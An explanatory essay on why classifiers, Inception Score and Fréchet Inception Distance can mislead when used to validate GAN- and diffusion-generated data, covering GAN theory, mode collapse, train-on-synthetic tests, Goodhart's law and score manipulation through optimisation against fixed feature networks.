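# Why a classifier used to validate GAN-generated data can mislead

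## Generators, discriminators and the classifiers used as validators

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into synthetic data, such as images or records of network traffic. The discriminator estimates whether an item is real or came from the generator. Researchers often use GANs to enlarge datasets that are too small, and many use another classifier to check whether the synthetic data are good enough to use. A classifier used this way, or any other network that scores generated data, is a validator.

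Suppose that a team has a few hundred labelled photographs of each of seven kinds of skin lesion, too few to train a reliable diagnostic model. It trains a conditional GAN, whose generator takes a class label along with the noise and produces an image of that class. It also trains an ordinary classifier on the real photographs. The team then generates ten thousand synthetic lesions and runs the classifier over them, and the classifier's label matches the requested label 98% of the time. The team concludes that the data are good. (The team and all its figures are invented.)

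The same inference appears in published work. *Modeling Feature Representations for Affective Speech using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a study of emotional speech, tested a classifier trained on real data on its synthetic data and held that higher accuracy would suggest that the two distributions were very similar. *On Improving the Performance of Glitch Classification for Gravitational Wave Detection* (2022), which deals with the noise bursts that disturb gravitational-wave detectors, reports about 99.3% on this kind of test, a score as high as the invented one. Both studies also trained a classifier on synthetic data and tested it on real data, which the invented team did not do.

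The 98% may be a correct measurement, but inferring "good" from it is doubtful. Judging that inference requires some knowledge of what GAN training does to a generator and what the classifier computes.

### The training game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator G takes a random vector z and returns a synthetic item G(z). The discriminator D takes an item x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training pursues two opposed aims on one quantity:

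$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. The left average is over real data and is largest when D gives them values near 1, while the right average is over generated data and is largest when D gives them values near 0. The algorithm alternates between updating the discriminator's weights on a small batch to raise the total and updating the generator's weights to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues advised that in practice the generator should instead maximize log D(G(z)), which has the same end point but gives a stronger training signal early on, when the discriminator rejects nearly all generated items.

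G appears only in the right-hand average. Real data therefore influence the generator only through the discriminator, and each update shifts the generator towards whatever the current discriminator rates as more likely to be real. In this sense, every GAN generator has already been optimized against a classifier.

What would success look like? For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

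$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where p_data is the distribution of real data and p_g that of generated data. Where real items are three times as common as generated ones, for example, it outputs 3/4. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this ideal discriminator back into the objective and proved that the result reaches its minimum, −log 4, if and only if p_g = p_data. At that point the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, because nothing remains to tell the two sources apart.

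Equality of distributions is a demanding condition. It implies that each generated item is a plausible real item and that everything in the real distribution also appears in the generated one (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019, *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*). For the skin-lesion team, this would mean generating unusual presentations as well as typical ones, each about as often as it occurs in the clinic.

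The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at each step. Actual training adjusts the weights of finite networks, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledges that the convergence results "do not apply" there because they depend on convexity. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a small part of the variety in the real data. The completion of training is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the output. A GAN also provides no explicit likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real data it has not trained on, which can be computed for many other generative models, so evaluators need some outside measure of quality.

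### The networks that do the scoring

Most image validators have been convolutional networks. These slide small learned filters across the image, so a local pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. Over many layers, the network combines these responses to detect larger patterns. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention to compute each patch's representation from all the others.

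A pretrained feature network can be of either type. It comes already trained on a large general dataset, and the evaluator uses its internal activations (the "features", a long list of numbers for each image) instead of its final output. The traditional choice is Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Newer choices include CLIP, trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images.

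### Four jobs for a classifier

"We validated the data with a classifier" can describe four different procedures, and a good result looks different in each.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | The usual reading of a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling generated samples by class | Generated samples and the class requested for each; a classifier trained on real data | Share of samples where the classifier's label matches the request | High accuracy: the samples are realistic and belong to their class |
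| Telling real from generated | A mixture of real and generated samples | Share of samples sorted correctly | Accuracy near 50%: the two sets are indistinguishable |
| Supplying features for a distance | A real set and a generated set | One number for the gap between the two sets of features | Small distance: the distributions are similar |
| Training on generated data, testing on real data | Labelled generated samples for training, labelled real ones for testing | Accuracy on the real samples | Accuracy near that of a classifier trained on real data: the samples are realistic and varied |

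The skin-lesion team used its classifier for labelling. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, call the resulting accuracy GAN-test and treat it as a measure of image quality. Their target is the classifier's accuracy on unseen real images, which is a more careful standard than "as high as possible". *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison, using synthetic attack records as the test set for a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote). Precision and recall mostly matched the values on the original test data.

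A GAN's discriminator is trained to tell real data from generated data, which makes it an obvious candidate for validating the output, but it can miss differences that people detect. *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) tested two dermatologists and the discriminator of StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, on 100 real and 100 synthetic melanoma images. The discriminator classified 59.5% correctly, which looks close to the ideal of 50%, but it labeled most images synthetic and was right on 84% of the synthetic images and only 35% of the real ones. One of the dermatologists reached 71% overall and recognized 91% of the synthetic images, so there were differences to detect. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) makes the general point that chance-level performance is consistent both with a faithful generator and with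 a classifier that has failed to learn the relevant differences. The classifier two-sample test in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) trains a new classifier instead of reusing the discriminator, and compares its accuracy on unseen samples with chance.

The Classification Accuracy Score, named by Ravuri and Vinyals, is the accuracy on real data of a classifier trained on generated data. It comes closest to the use the skin-lesion team has in mind. People can draw very strong conclusions from a good result here too. In *Fast Simulation of a High Granularity Calorimeter by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), physicists who used a GAN to simulate particle detector readings wrote that similar classifier performance could count as "proof of high accuracy and diversity".

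The jobs are easy to confuse. *Generating Synthetic Malware Samples Using Generative AI* (2026) sensibly uses several of them side by side, but it describes training on synthetic data and testing on real data as replicating the principles of the Fréchet Inception Distance, although that distance involves no new training and no class labels.

### Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance

Two formulas have dominated the evaluation of GAN images, and both depend on the Inception network. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the Inception Score (IS) as an automatic substitute for human annotators:

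$$\text{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\, D_{\text{KL}}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))\big)$$

Here p(y|x) is the set of class probabilities that Inception assigns to one generated image, and p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all generated images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far p(y|x) departs from p(y). It is large when Inception labels the image confidently, so that p(y|x) concentrates on a single class, and the labels vary from image to image, so that p(y) spreads over many classes. If Inception labelled every image with complete certainty, the score would be 10 if the labels fell evenly on ten classes and 1, the minimum, if they all fell on one class.

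No real image enters the calculation. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, regarded this as a drawback and introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which does compare the two sets. The evaluator passes real and generated images through Inception, records the activations of its last pooling layer, and computes the mean m and covariance matrix C of each set:

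$$\text{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value is better. The squared difference of means is small when generated and real images have similar features on average. The trace term is small when the features also vary by similar amounts and in similar combinations. With one feature, the formula reduces to (m_r − m_g)² + (s_r − s_g)², where s is the standard deviation, so too little spread raises the value even when the average is right.

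Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging face photographs to increasing degrees with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in more and more unrelated images. FID rose steadily with the damage, while IS did not track it reliably. FID became the standard metric, and according to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026), researchers who judge synthetic images by a single metric still use FID most often, assuming that it also identifies images that help a classifier.

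The same distance can be computed with any feature network, and the choice of network affects how well it predicts the usefulness of synthetic data. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) correlated the Fréchet distance with the best F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) that three classifiers reached after training with synthetic examples. The correlation was 0.52 with CLIP features and 0.11 with DINOv2 features. Both should have been strongly negative, since a lower distance is supposed to indicate better data.

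### When a score counts as evidence

A generator can score well on any of these measures because its data resembles the real data, or because somebody adjusted it until the score improved. The central problem with classifier-based validation is that a score is evidence of quality only while the generator has not been fitted to the classifier.

While that condition holds, classifier scores can be quite informative. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained one GAN per dataset and measured how accurately a large pool of classifiers, of several architectures and with no part in the GAN's training, labelled its samples. Those accuracies came close to the classifiers' accuracies on real test images, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.80 on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet. This result is about ranking classifiers and doesn't show that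 the images are good, but it would be hard to explain if accuracy on GAN samples were meaningless.

In a test by Salimans and colleagues, human annotators correctly sorted 78.7% of a mixture of real and generated images. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score (IS), the figure fell to 71.4%, so the highest-scoring samples were harder for people to spot. However, the researchers recommend IS only as a rough guide to models "trained via some independent criterion", because optimizing it directly produces adversarial examples, which are inputs adjusted so that a network gives a confident wrong answer.

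The warning is an instance of Goodhart's law, which dates from 1975, when the economist Charles Goodhart observed that monetary measures broke down once central banks had made them targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) quotes Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on how the discrepancy between measure and goal is distributed, and that long tails, in which rare discrepancies are very large, favour the strong form. For a GAN, the score would rise under both forms, but the images would stop improving under the weak form and get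 worse under the strong one.

A generator can also be fitted to its scorer to different degrees, and some fitting is routine. Heusel and colleagues, who introduced FID, used it, or a related divergence for text, to tune learning rates and decide when to stop training. For one family of models they computed FID every 1,000 updates, so a run of 225,000 updates gave them about 225 versions of the generator to choose from. Picking the best of 225 fits the generator to the score only mildly compared with gradient descent on the score itself, which can change every weight in the generator at every step. The skin-lesion team's 98% is therefore fairly good evidence of recognizable classes if the team computed it once, on a finished generator. It is weaker evidence if the team trained forty generators and kept the highest-scoring one, and weaker still if the classifier's output was part of the generator's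 training objective.

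## What a high validator score does not show

A classifier can give poor data a high score even when nobody has fitted the generator to that classifier. A classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion assigns every image one of seven labels, and its accuracy depends only on those labels. An image may get the right label because it is a faithful picture of a melanoma, or because it has the one or two features that the classifier relies on. A thousand copies of one correctly labelled image also score as well as a thousand different correctly labelled images.

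Suppose a validator for a ten-class dataset labels 92% of unseen real images correctly, and the generator has memorized one training photograph from each class, which it returns for every request for that class. The validator was trained on thousands of photographs, including those ten, and it labels all ten correctly, as classifiers usually do with their training data. Ten thousand generated samples then contain only ten distinct images, but the validator's accuracy on them is 100%, eight points higher than on unseen real images. If the validator is also fully confident of each label, a ten-class version of the Inception Score reaches its maximum too.

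A score above the real-image accuracy is suspicious, and Shmelkov and colleagues treat a large excess as a sign that the generator has memorized its training set. But a generator can memorize images without producing a large excess. If it repeats a hundred real images per class, none of which the validator trained on, it will score close to 92%, as an ideal generator should, while leaving out nearly all the variety in the data.

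A correct label implies less when the categories are broad. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) used a classifier that recognizes nine combinations of body part and scanner, such as brain MRI and chest CT. If it labels a generated chest CT correctly, the scan looks more like a chest CT than like any of the other eight categories. This implies little about whether a radiologist would find the lungs plausible. The study also scored the classifier on held-out real scans for comparison and ran the reverse test, which trains on generated scans. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on the real photographs of CIFAR-10 labelled images from three generators with up to 96.86% accuracy. That figure supports nothing stronger than the study's inference that the generated images keep the content of their classes but differ from real ones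 in distribution.

### What a discriminator of limited size can detect

A classifier that separates real from generated data would immediately detect the ten-image generator, because it could learn to reject those ten images. Goodfellow and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, that the two distributions are equal, but it assumes a discriminator with unlimited capacity.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out what remains of this guarantee when the discriminator has only p adjustable parameters. They measure the gap between two distributions μ and ν by how well the best discriminator D in a given class 𝓕 can separate them:

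$$d(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F} S(D)-S(\tfrac12),\qquad\text{where}\quad S(D)=\mathbb E_{\mu}\,\phi(D)+\mathbb E_{\nu}\,\phi(1-D)$$

Choosing the logarithm for φ gives the original GAN objective, up to a constant. The subtracted term is the score of a discriminator that always outputs 1/2, so a distance of zero means no network in the class does better than guessing.

Now draw m items at random from the real distribution μ, and let μ̂ be the distribution that produces only those m items, each with probability 1/m. The theorem concerns the case where

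$$m \ge \frac{c\,p\,\Delta^2\log(L L_\phi p/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

with c a universal constant. With probability at least 1 − e^(−p), the distance between μ and μ̂ is then at most ε. In other words, a generator that can produce only about p/ε² different items, times a logarithmic factor, can look nearly perfect to every discriminator with p parameters.

The theorem makes no assumption about the real data, but it requires φ to stay between −Δ and Δ and to change at most L_φ times as fast as its input. The plain logarithm is unbounded near zero, so the theorem covers a softened version, log(δ + (1 − δ)x), instead. The discriminator's parameters must lie in a bounded region, and a change in them may change its output by at most L times as much. This last condition is mild because the result depends only on the logarithm of L.

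The bound rests on a sampling argument. For one fixed discriminator, the average output over m random items is close to the average over the whole distribution, much as an opinion poll approximates a population. The bound requires this to hold for every other discriminator in the class too, including any that might exploit the peculiarities of the particular sample. Small changes in the parameters barely change the output, so the number of discriminators that differ appreciably is limited, and its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to p. Once m is large enough relative to p, the approximation holds for all of them together. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help it distinguish the sample from the whole distribution, because its capacity is the constraint. The bound also covers any new classifier of the same kind and size, including one that a team trains after the generator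 is finished.

The theorem shows that a generator may not have learned the distribution even when the discriminator can do no better than guess. It does not predict severe mode collapse. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million images, before the constant and the logarithm, which is more than most training sets contain. The theorem also proves only that such a low-variety solution exists, not that training finds it.

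Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, showed that GANs can in principle avoid this problem and learn the distribution from a manageable number of samples. This requires finding discriminators that are good at separating the outputs of the particular class of generators in use. *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) showed that a nearly optimal solution can still have limited variety in encoder-decoder GANs, which also learn to map images back to noise. Researchers had hoped that learning this mapping would prevent collapse.

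### Counting images with the birthday paradox

Whether real GANs have limited variety has to be tested, but nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of images for repeats. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on the birthday paradox, which is that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. The test estimates the support size, the number of distinct images that a generator can produce. The evaluator draws a sample of s images, uses a program to find the 20 or so most similar pairs, checks those pairs by eye for near-duplicates, and repeats this with new samples. If samples of size s often contain a duplicate, the support size is probably around s².

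The arithmetic is simple. With N equally likely images, a sample of M contains at least one repeat with probability of about

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{M^2}{2N}\right)$$

This gives 39% when M is the square root of N and 50% when M is about 1.18 times that, so s² slightly overstates the support size.

CelebA contains just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. A sample of about 400 faces from DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN trained on CelebA, had an even chance of containing a duplicate. This implies that DCGAN could produce fewer than roughly 160,000 distinct faces, which is less than the number of training photographs. ALI, an encoder-decoder GAN, needed a sample of 1,000 for the same chance, which implies about a million distinct faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the generators had not just memorized their data. Even a million faces is few compared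 with the possible combinations of features, expression, pose and lighting.

The CIFAR-10 result is more directly relevant to validator scores. Arora and Zhang tested Stacked GAN, which had the best Inception Score on that dataset at the time, 8.59. They needed samples of 500 images to find duplicates among aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, but only 50 for automobiles and for frogs. The s² rule implies that Stacked GAN could produce only about 2,500 different automobiles, fewer than the 6,000 in CIFAR-10.

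They also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes. The estimated variety grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off. This fits the theorem, although they call the experiment a crude first test.

The method has its own weaknesses. If one image makes up 10% of the output, a sample of 20 will probably contain a repeat even if the other 90% is highly varied, although a generator that lopsided is still flawed. The comparison also fails on blurry or noisy images. On CIFAR-10, finding similar pairs required a classifier's features, so the method doesn't avoid learned networks altogether. A poor similarity measure at least errs in the generator's favour, because missed duplicates raise the estimate of variety.

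Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder outside photography. *Estimating the Support Size of GANs for High Energy Physics* applied the test to a GAN that simulates particle showers in a detector, and matched showers by shape. The estimated support size was 400 for the GAN and over 4,000 for conventional simulation. Only the comparison is informative, because a different definition of "duplicate" would change both numbers. The paper identifies that definition as the method's greatest limitation.

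### GAN-test and GAN-train

A team with labelled data can check for missing variety without counting duplicates, by training a classifier on the generated data and testing it on real data. Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, named this "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" and the opposite direction "Train on Real, Test on Synthetic". They preferred to train on synthetic data because mode collapse doesn't lower the score when the classifier is trained on real data. In their test on handwritten digits, a classifier trained and tested on real data reached 99.1%. Training on real digits and testing on synthetic ones gave 98.8%, which alone would have suggested almost no loss, but the reverse gave 97.5%.

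Shmelkov and colleagues' GAN-test trains a classifier on real images and tests it on generated ones. Their GAN-train does the reverse. They compared the two on four datasets of increasing difficulty, which were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and ImageNet (1,000 classes). SNGAN and WGAN-GP were leading GANs in 2018. PixelCNN++ predicts an image pixel by pixel and is not a GAN. All values are percentages.

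| Dataset | Generator | Trained and tested on real images | GAN-test | GAN-train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SNGAN | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGAN | 92.8 | 87.3 | 82.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DCGAN | 92.8 | 58.2 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGAN | 69.4 | 59.4 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | WGAN-GP (10 million parameters) | 69.4 | 40.4 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 69.4 | 27.5 | 4.8 |
| ImageNet, 128×128 pixels | SNGAN | 59.1 | 39.5 | 9.3 |

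SNGAN's GAN-test and GAN-train accuracies are nearly equal on digits, but the gap widens as the data become harder. On ImageNet, its GAN-test accuracy is two thirds of the real-image accuracy, while its GAN-train accuracy is less than a sixth. A team that looked only at GAN-test would correctly conclude that many of the images were recognizable, but might then train on them and get very poor results. FID does not reliably reveal such differences. On CIFAR-100, SNGAN and the larger WGAN-GP have the same FID, 15.6, but their GAN-train accuracies differ by 18 points.

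None of these generators scored higher on GAN-test than the classifier did on real test images, but a stand-in for a generator did. Shmelkov and colleagues added mild noise to CIFAR-10's training images and treated the result as generated data. GAN-test was 95%, above the 92.8% for unseen real images, much as in the ten-image example. When they kept only 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy images, GAN-test stayed at 95%, while GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%. FID rose from 27.1 to 29.6, a small change that could equally have come from slightly worse images.

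### The Classification Accuracy Score on ImageNet

In 2019, Ravuri and Vinyals ran the same kind of test on a larger scale with BigGAN-deep, then a state-of-the-art GAN. They replaced every image in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a standard ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) on the replacements, and measured its accuracy on the real validation images. If the generator had captured the data distribution, the accuracy should have been close to that of a ResNet-50 trained on the real images.

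At 256×256 pixels, training on BigGAN-deep images instead of real ones lowered the classifier's top-1 accuracy, which counts only its first guess, from 73.09% to 42.65%, a relative fall of 41.6%. Top-5 accuracy, which accepts the right class anywhere among the first five guesses, dropped from 91.47% to 65.92%, a relative fall of 27.9%. (The paper's abstract swaps the two relative falls.) The averages hide complete failures on balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas, where the classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images did not recognize a single real image.

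Choosing a generator by IS or FID would have meant picking BigGAN-deep over VQ-VAE-2, which is not a GAN. VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse IS and an FID of 38.05 against 11.78 for BigGAN-deep, yet training on VQ-VAE-2's images gave 54.83% top-1 accuracy, 12 points more than training on BigGAN-deep's. The scores also disagreed with accuracy within BigGAN-deep, whose users can restrict the range of the random input (truncation) to get cleaner but less varied images. At the tightest setting, IS was 339, slightly above the 332 of real images, but the classifier trained on the generated images reached only 5.11% accuracy. Across the settings, a higher IS went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.86), while FID had almost no relation to accuracy (0.16).

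### Training on generated images in 2026

The GANs in these experiments are now outdated, so the results don't show whether the problem persists in newer models that make better images. The best recent evidence on this concerns text-to-image diffusion models, which turn noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen such models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a ResNet-50 on those images, and tested it on real photographs.

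Classifiers trained on images from newer models were consistently less accurate on real photographs, even though the newer images looked better and followed their prompts more closely. When the prompt was just the name of the class, models with higher CLIPScores, which use the network CLIP to measure how well an image matches its prompt, tended to yield less accurate classifiers. So a validator's score rose while the data became less useful, and there was no evidence that the developers had optimized for that score.

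Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline to a narrow, polished style that leaves out much of the variety in real photographs. Prompting with detailed captions improved the results, but they had produced those captions by describing real training images, and a team short of real data would have few of those. Some generated data may still be useful. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that diffusion images of the CIFAR-10 classes could not replace real training images but showed promise as an addition to them.

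### What training on synthetic data misses

A good result on the reverse test is better evidence of variety than a high GAN-test score, but not proof of realism. Ravuri and Vinyals give the counterexample of a generator that produces perfect images half the time and pure static the other half. For any real image x, the static halves both the probability that the generator produces x within a given class and the probability that it produces x at all. The ratio of the two is the same as in the real data, so a classifier can learn the correct class boundaries from the good half. The classifier's accuracy may be excellent even though half of the generator's output is useless as images.

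When Shmelkov and colleagues replaced between 1% and 20% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images with black and white specks, GAN-train barely changed, while GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%. DCGAN shows a weaker form of the same pattern in the table above, where its GAN-train score is higher than its GAN-test score.

Useful data can also be easy to identify as synthetic. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), which used modern image generators prompted with captions of real photographs, a neural network easily distinguished the generated images from the real ones. Models' errors on the synthetic data still gave at least a rough indication of their errors on real data. The study also found classifiers whose poor performance on real images would go unnoticed if models were selected using synthetic data alone, but according to the paper, ordinary training would almost certainly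 never produce them.

A high score also does not rule out copying. A generator that memorizes its whole training set supplies the same training data as the original, so it gets the same score. This matters particularly for medical data, where teams often want synthetic records so they can avoid sharing real patients' records.

The score also depends partly on which classifier is trained. When Shmelkov and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 tests with random forests, the ranking of the four GANs stayed the same, but SNGAN's GAN-train accuracy fell from 45.0% to 15.2%. For the diffusion images, Adamkiewicz and colleagues found a much smaller gap to real data with a network given only depth maps, which preserve shape and remove texture, than with one that used small patches of the image. According to *Fast and Useful* (2026), the prompts, dataset size and learning procedure also affect the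 result.

In one study of skin lesions, changing the classifier's architecture reversed a practical conclusion. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* first used Swin-B, a transformer, and then repeated its experiments with ResNet-50. The ranking of methods for selecting synthetic images was much the same on average, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the study's own selection algorithm did not help on ResNet-50, even after the researchers derived new weights for that network, and they did not establish why.

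Whether generated images help also depends on how they are used. Ravuri and Vinyals found that the tightly truncated BigGAN-deep images, which were nearly useless as a replacement for ImageNet, raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points when added to the real images. Adding more varied samples, which had done better as a replacement, lowered it. A team that wants to supplement a few hundred real lesion images should therefore train its planned diagnostic network on the mixture and test it on real images that neither the generator nor the classifier has seen.

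## How a generator learns to satisfy a fixed validator

A generator becomes fitted to a validator when the validator's outputs influence which images the generator produces. The risk is greatest with a fixed validator, one whose weights no longer change, because its errors stay the same while the generator adapts. A GAN's discriminator, by contrast, keeps training on the generator's latest output, so it can learn to reject images it once accepted.

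The generator can adapt more closely to the validator when it receives more information from it. The gradient of a classifier's output gives one number per pixel and colour channel, or 3,072 numbers for each 32×32 image at each step. Choosing the best of 225 saved generators, as Heusel and colleagues could do with FID, provides less than eight bits in total, because eight bits are enough to pick one item out of 256.

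### Adjusting images along the gradient

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed how far gradients can raise an Inception Score, which has a maximum of 1,000 because Inception has 1,000 classes. They assigned each image a target class, cycling through the classes in order, and repeatedly changed each pixel by a small fixed amount in whichever direction raised the probability of that class.

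Altering the output of a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) trained on CIFAR-10 in this way produced a score of 900.15, when the best published scores were around 10. The altered images looked no more natural than the originals. Images that started as random pixels scored even higher, at 986.10.

Barratt and Sharma also give a one-dimensional example that uses the best possible classifier. The real data come equally from two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and 1. The classifier is unsure near zero and more confident further out. A generator that maximizes the score therefore produces only enormous negative and enormous positive numbers, in equal proportion, and reaches the two-class maximum of 2. The real data score lower. Better training would not help, since the classifier is already optimal for the real data.

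Images of pure noise can score well on FID, even though it compares generated images with real ones. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) tested both FID and IS on such images in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*. For FID, they paired each noise image with a real image and adjusted the noise over 100 gradient steps until its Inception features resembled the real image's, which gave the two sets similar feature statistics. For IS, they gave each noise image a random label and adjusted the image until Inception assigned that label confidently.

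| Images | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | IS | 11.54 | 250.74 |
| Optimized noise | IS | 94.87 | 136.82 |
| Optimized noise | FID | 9.94 | 1.05 |

In the opposite attack, changes too small to see raised the FID between ImageNet and its altered copy to about 7,900. Alfarra and colleagues then replaced Inception with a version trained on deliberately perturbed images, and changes of the same size produced a distance of at most 21. This makes the score harder to manipulate, but they note that no existing metric measures visual quality directly.

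Anyone who looked at the noise images would notice the problem, but other manipulations are invisible. *MIND* (2026) reduced FID to about 11% of its original value by adjusting images this way. The warning sign there is a very large improvement in the score when the images look no better.

### Fréchet hacking in one-step generators

These experiments adjusted images directly, so they show that the scores can be fooled, but not that a generator will learn to fool them. In training, the gradient passes through the image to the generator's weights, and one set of weights has to work for every image.

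The newest evidence concerns one-step image generators, which come from research on diffusion models but produce an image in a single pass, like a GAN. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) introduced FD-loss, which trains an existing generator further by minimizing the Fréchet distance between real and generated images in the features of frozen networks. The method computes the statistics of the real images once, before this training, and then uses no real images, so everything the generator learns about them at this stage comes through the frozen networks.

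Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvFD* that such training can lead to what they call "Fréchet hacking". The Fréchet distance measured in the network used for training keeps falling, while the images or the distances in other networks stop improving or get worse. In one demonstration, they froze a one-step generator called pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower FID. The pattern caused visible artefacts, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

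In another experiment, they trained a generator called JiT-B on Inception features alone and also measured its images with CLIP. To compare networks, they used FDr, the Fréchet distance of generated images divided by that of real validation images in the same network. A value of 1.0 means the generated images are as close to the reference as the real ones are. Between 50,000 and 75,000 training steps, FDr fell by 29.4% under Inception but rose by 8.5% under CLIP. A team that tracked only Inception would have concluded that the generator was still improving.

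### Why optimization often helps at first

Optimizing a fixed validator can also produce large, real improvements. When Gao and colleagues applied FD-loss to pMF-B with three training networks (Inception, SigLIP and MAE), the generator's average FDr under three networks not used in training (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP) fell from 11.82 to 4.49. Two larger versions of the generator also improved, from 7.62 to 2.72 and from 6.09 to 2.69. If the generators had only exploited peculiarities of the training networks, FDr under the other networks should not have fallen this much.

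A toy model shows how the same training can first improve images and then make them worse. Suppose an image has a real defect of size u, such as a distorted shape, and a noise pattern of amplitude w, which can be positive or negative. The true error is Q = u² + w². The validator measures T = (u + 0.1w)², so a negative w can cancel the defect in the measurement. Training reduces T by gradient descent, which changes u ten times as fast as w. The generator's limited capacity keeps u from falling below 1.

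| Stage | Defect u | Noise w | Measured error T | True error Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Defect reaches its minimum | 1 | −0.9 | 0.83 | 1.81 |
| Training ends | 1 | −10 | 0 | 101 |

The first phase removes 99% of the measured error and 98% of the true error. After that, only more noise can lower the measured error, and removing the last 1% undoes all the earlier reduction in true error. This would be the strong form of Goodhart's law.

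The two phases differ in what the generator still has to correct. Early on, it makes gross mistakes that most feature networks detect, so correcting them improves those networks' scores. Once the generator has corrected the mistakes it can, further gains increasingly come from changes that improve only the training network's score. Because the training score falls in both phases, it can't be used to distinguish them. The score from a network with different blind spots should change direction between the phases, as CLIP's did for JiT-B.

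A generator can also get worse after long training without exploiting the networks it trains against. When Gao and colleagues trained JiT-B with the three-network FD-loss for longer, its average FDr on the held-out networks rose only from 8.45 to 8.63. Their published averages imply that its average on the three training networks rose much more, from 2.6 to 6.8. A generator exploiting those networks should have kept improving on them, so this run looks more like unstable training.

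### A feature network that keeps learning

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose AdvFD, which keeps the three frozen networks and adds a trainable copy of Inception. Training alternates between updating the trainable network to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images and updating the generator to reduce it. If the generator starts to exploit a weakness in the trainable network, the network can change so that exploiting it no longer reduces the distance. This brings back something like a GAN's discriminator, except that the network outputs a list of features instead of a single real-or-fake score.

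The trainable network could increase the Fréchet distance without finding any new difference between the images, because multiplying all its features by c multiplies the distance by c². AdvFD prevents this by "whitening" the features. It subtracts the mean of the real features and rescales by their covariance, so that the real features always have mean zero and unit variance in every direction. Without this step, JiT-B's FID ended at 10.69 instead of 0.79.

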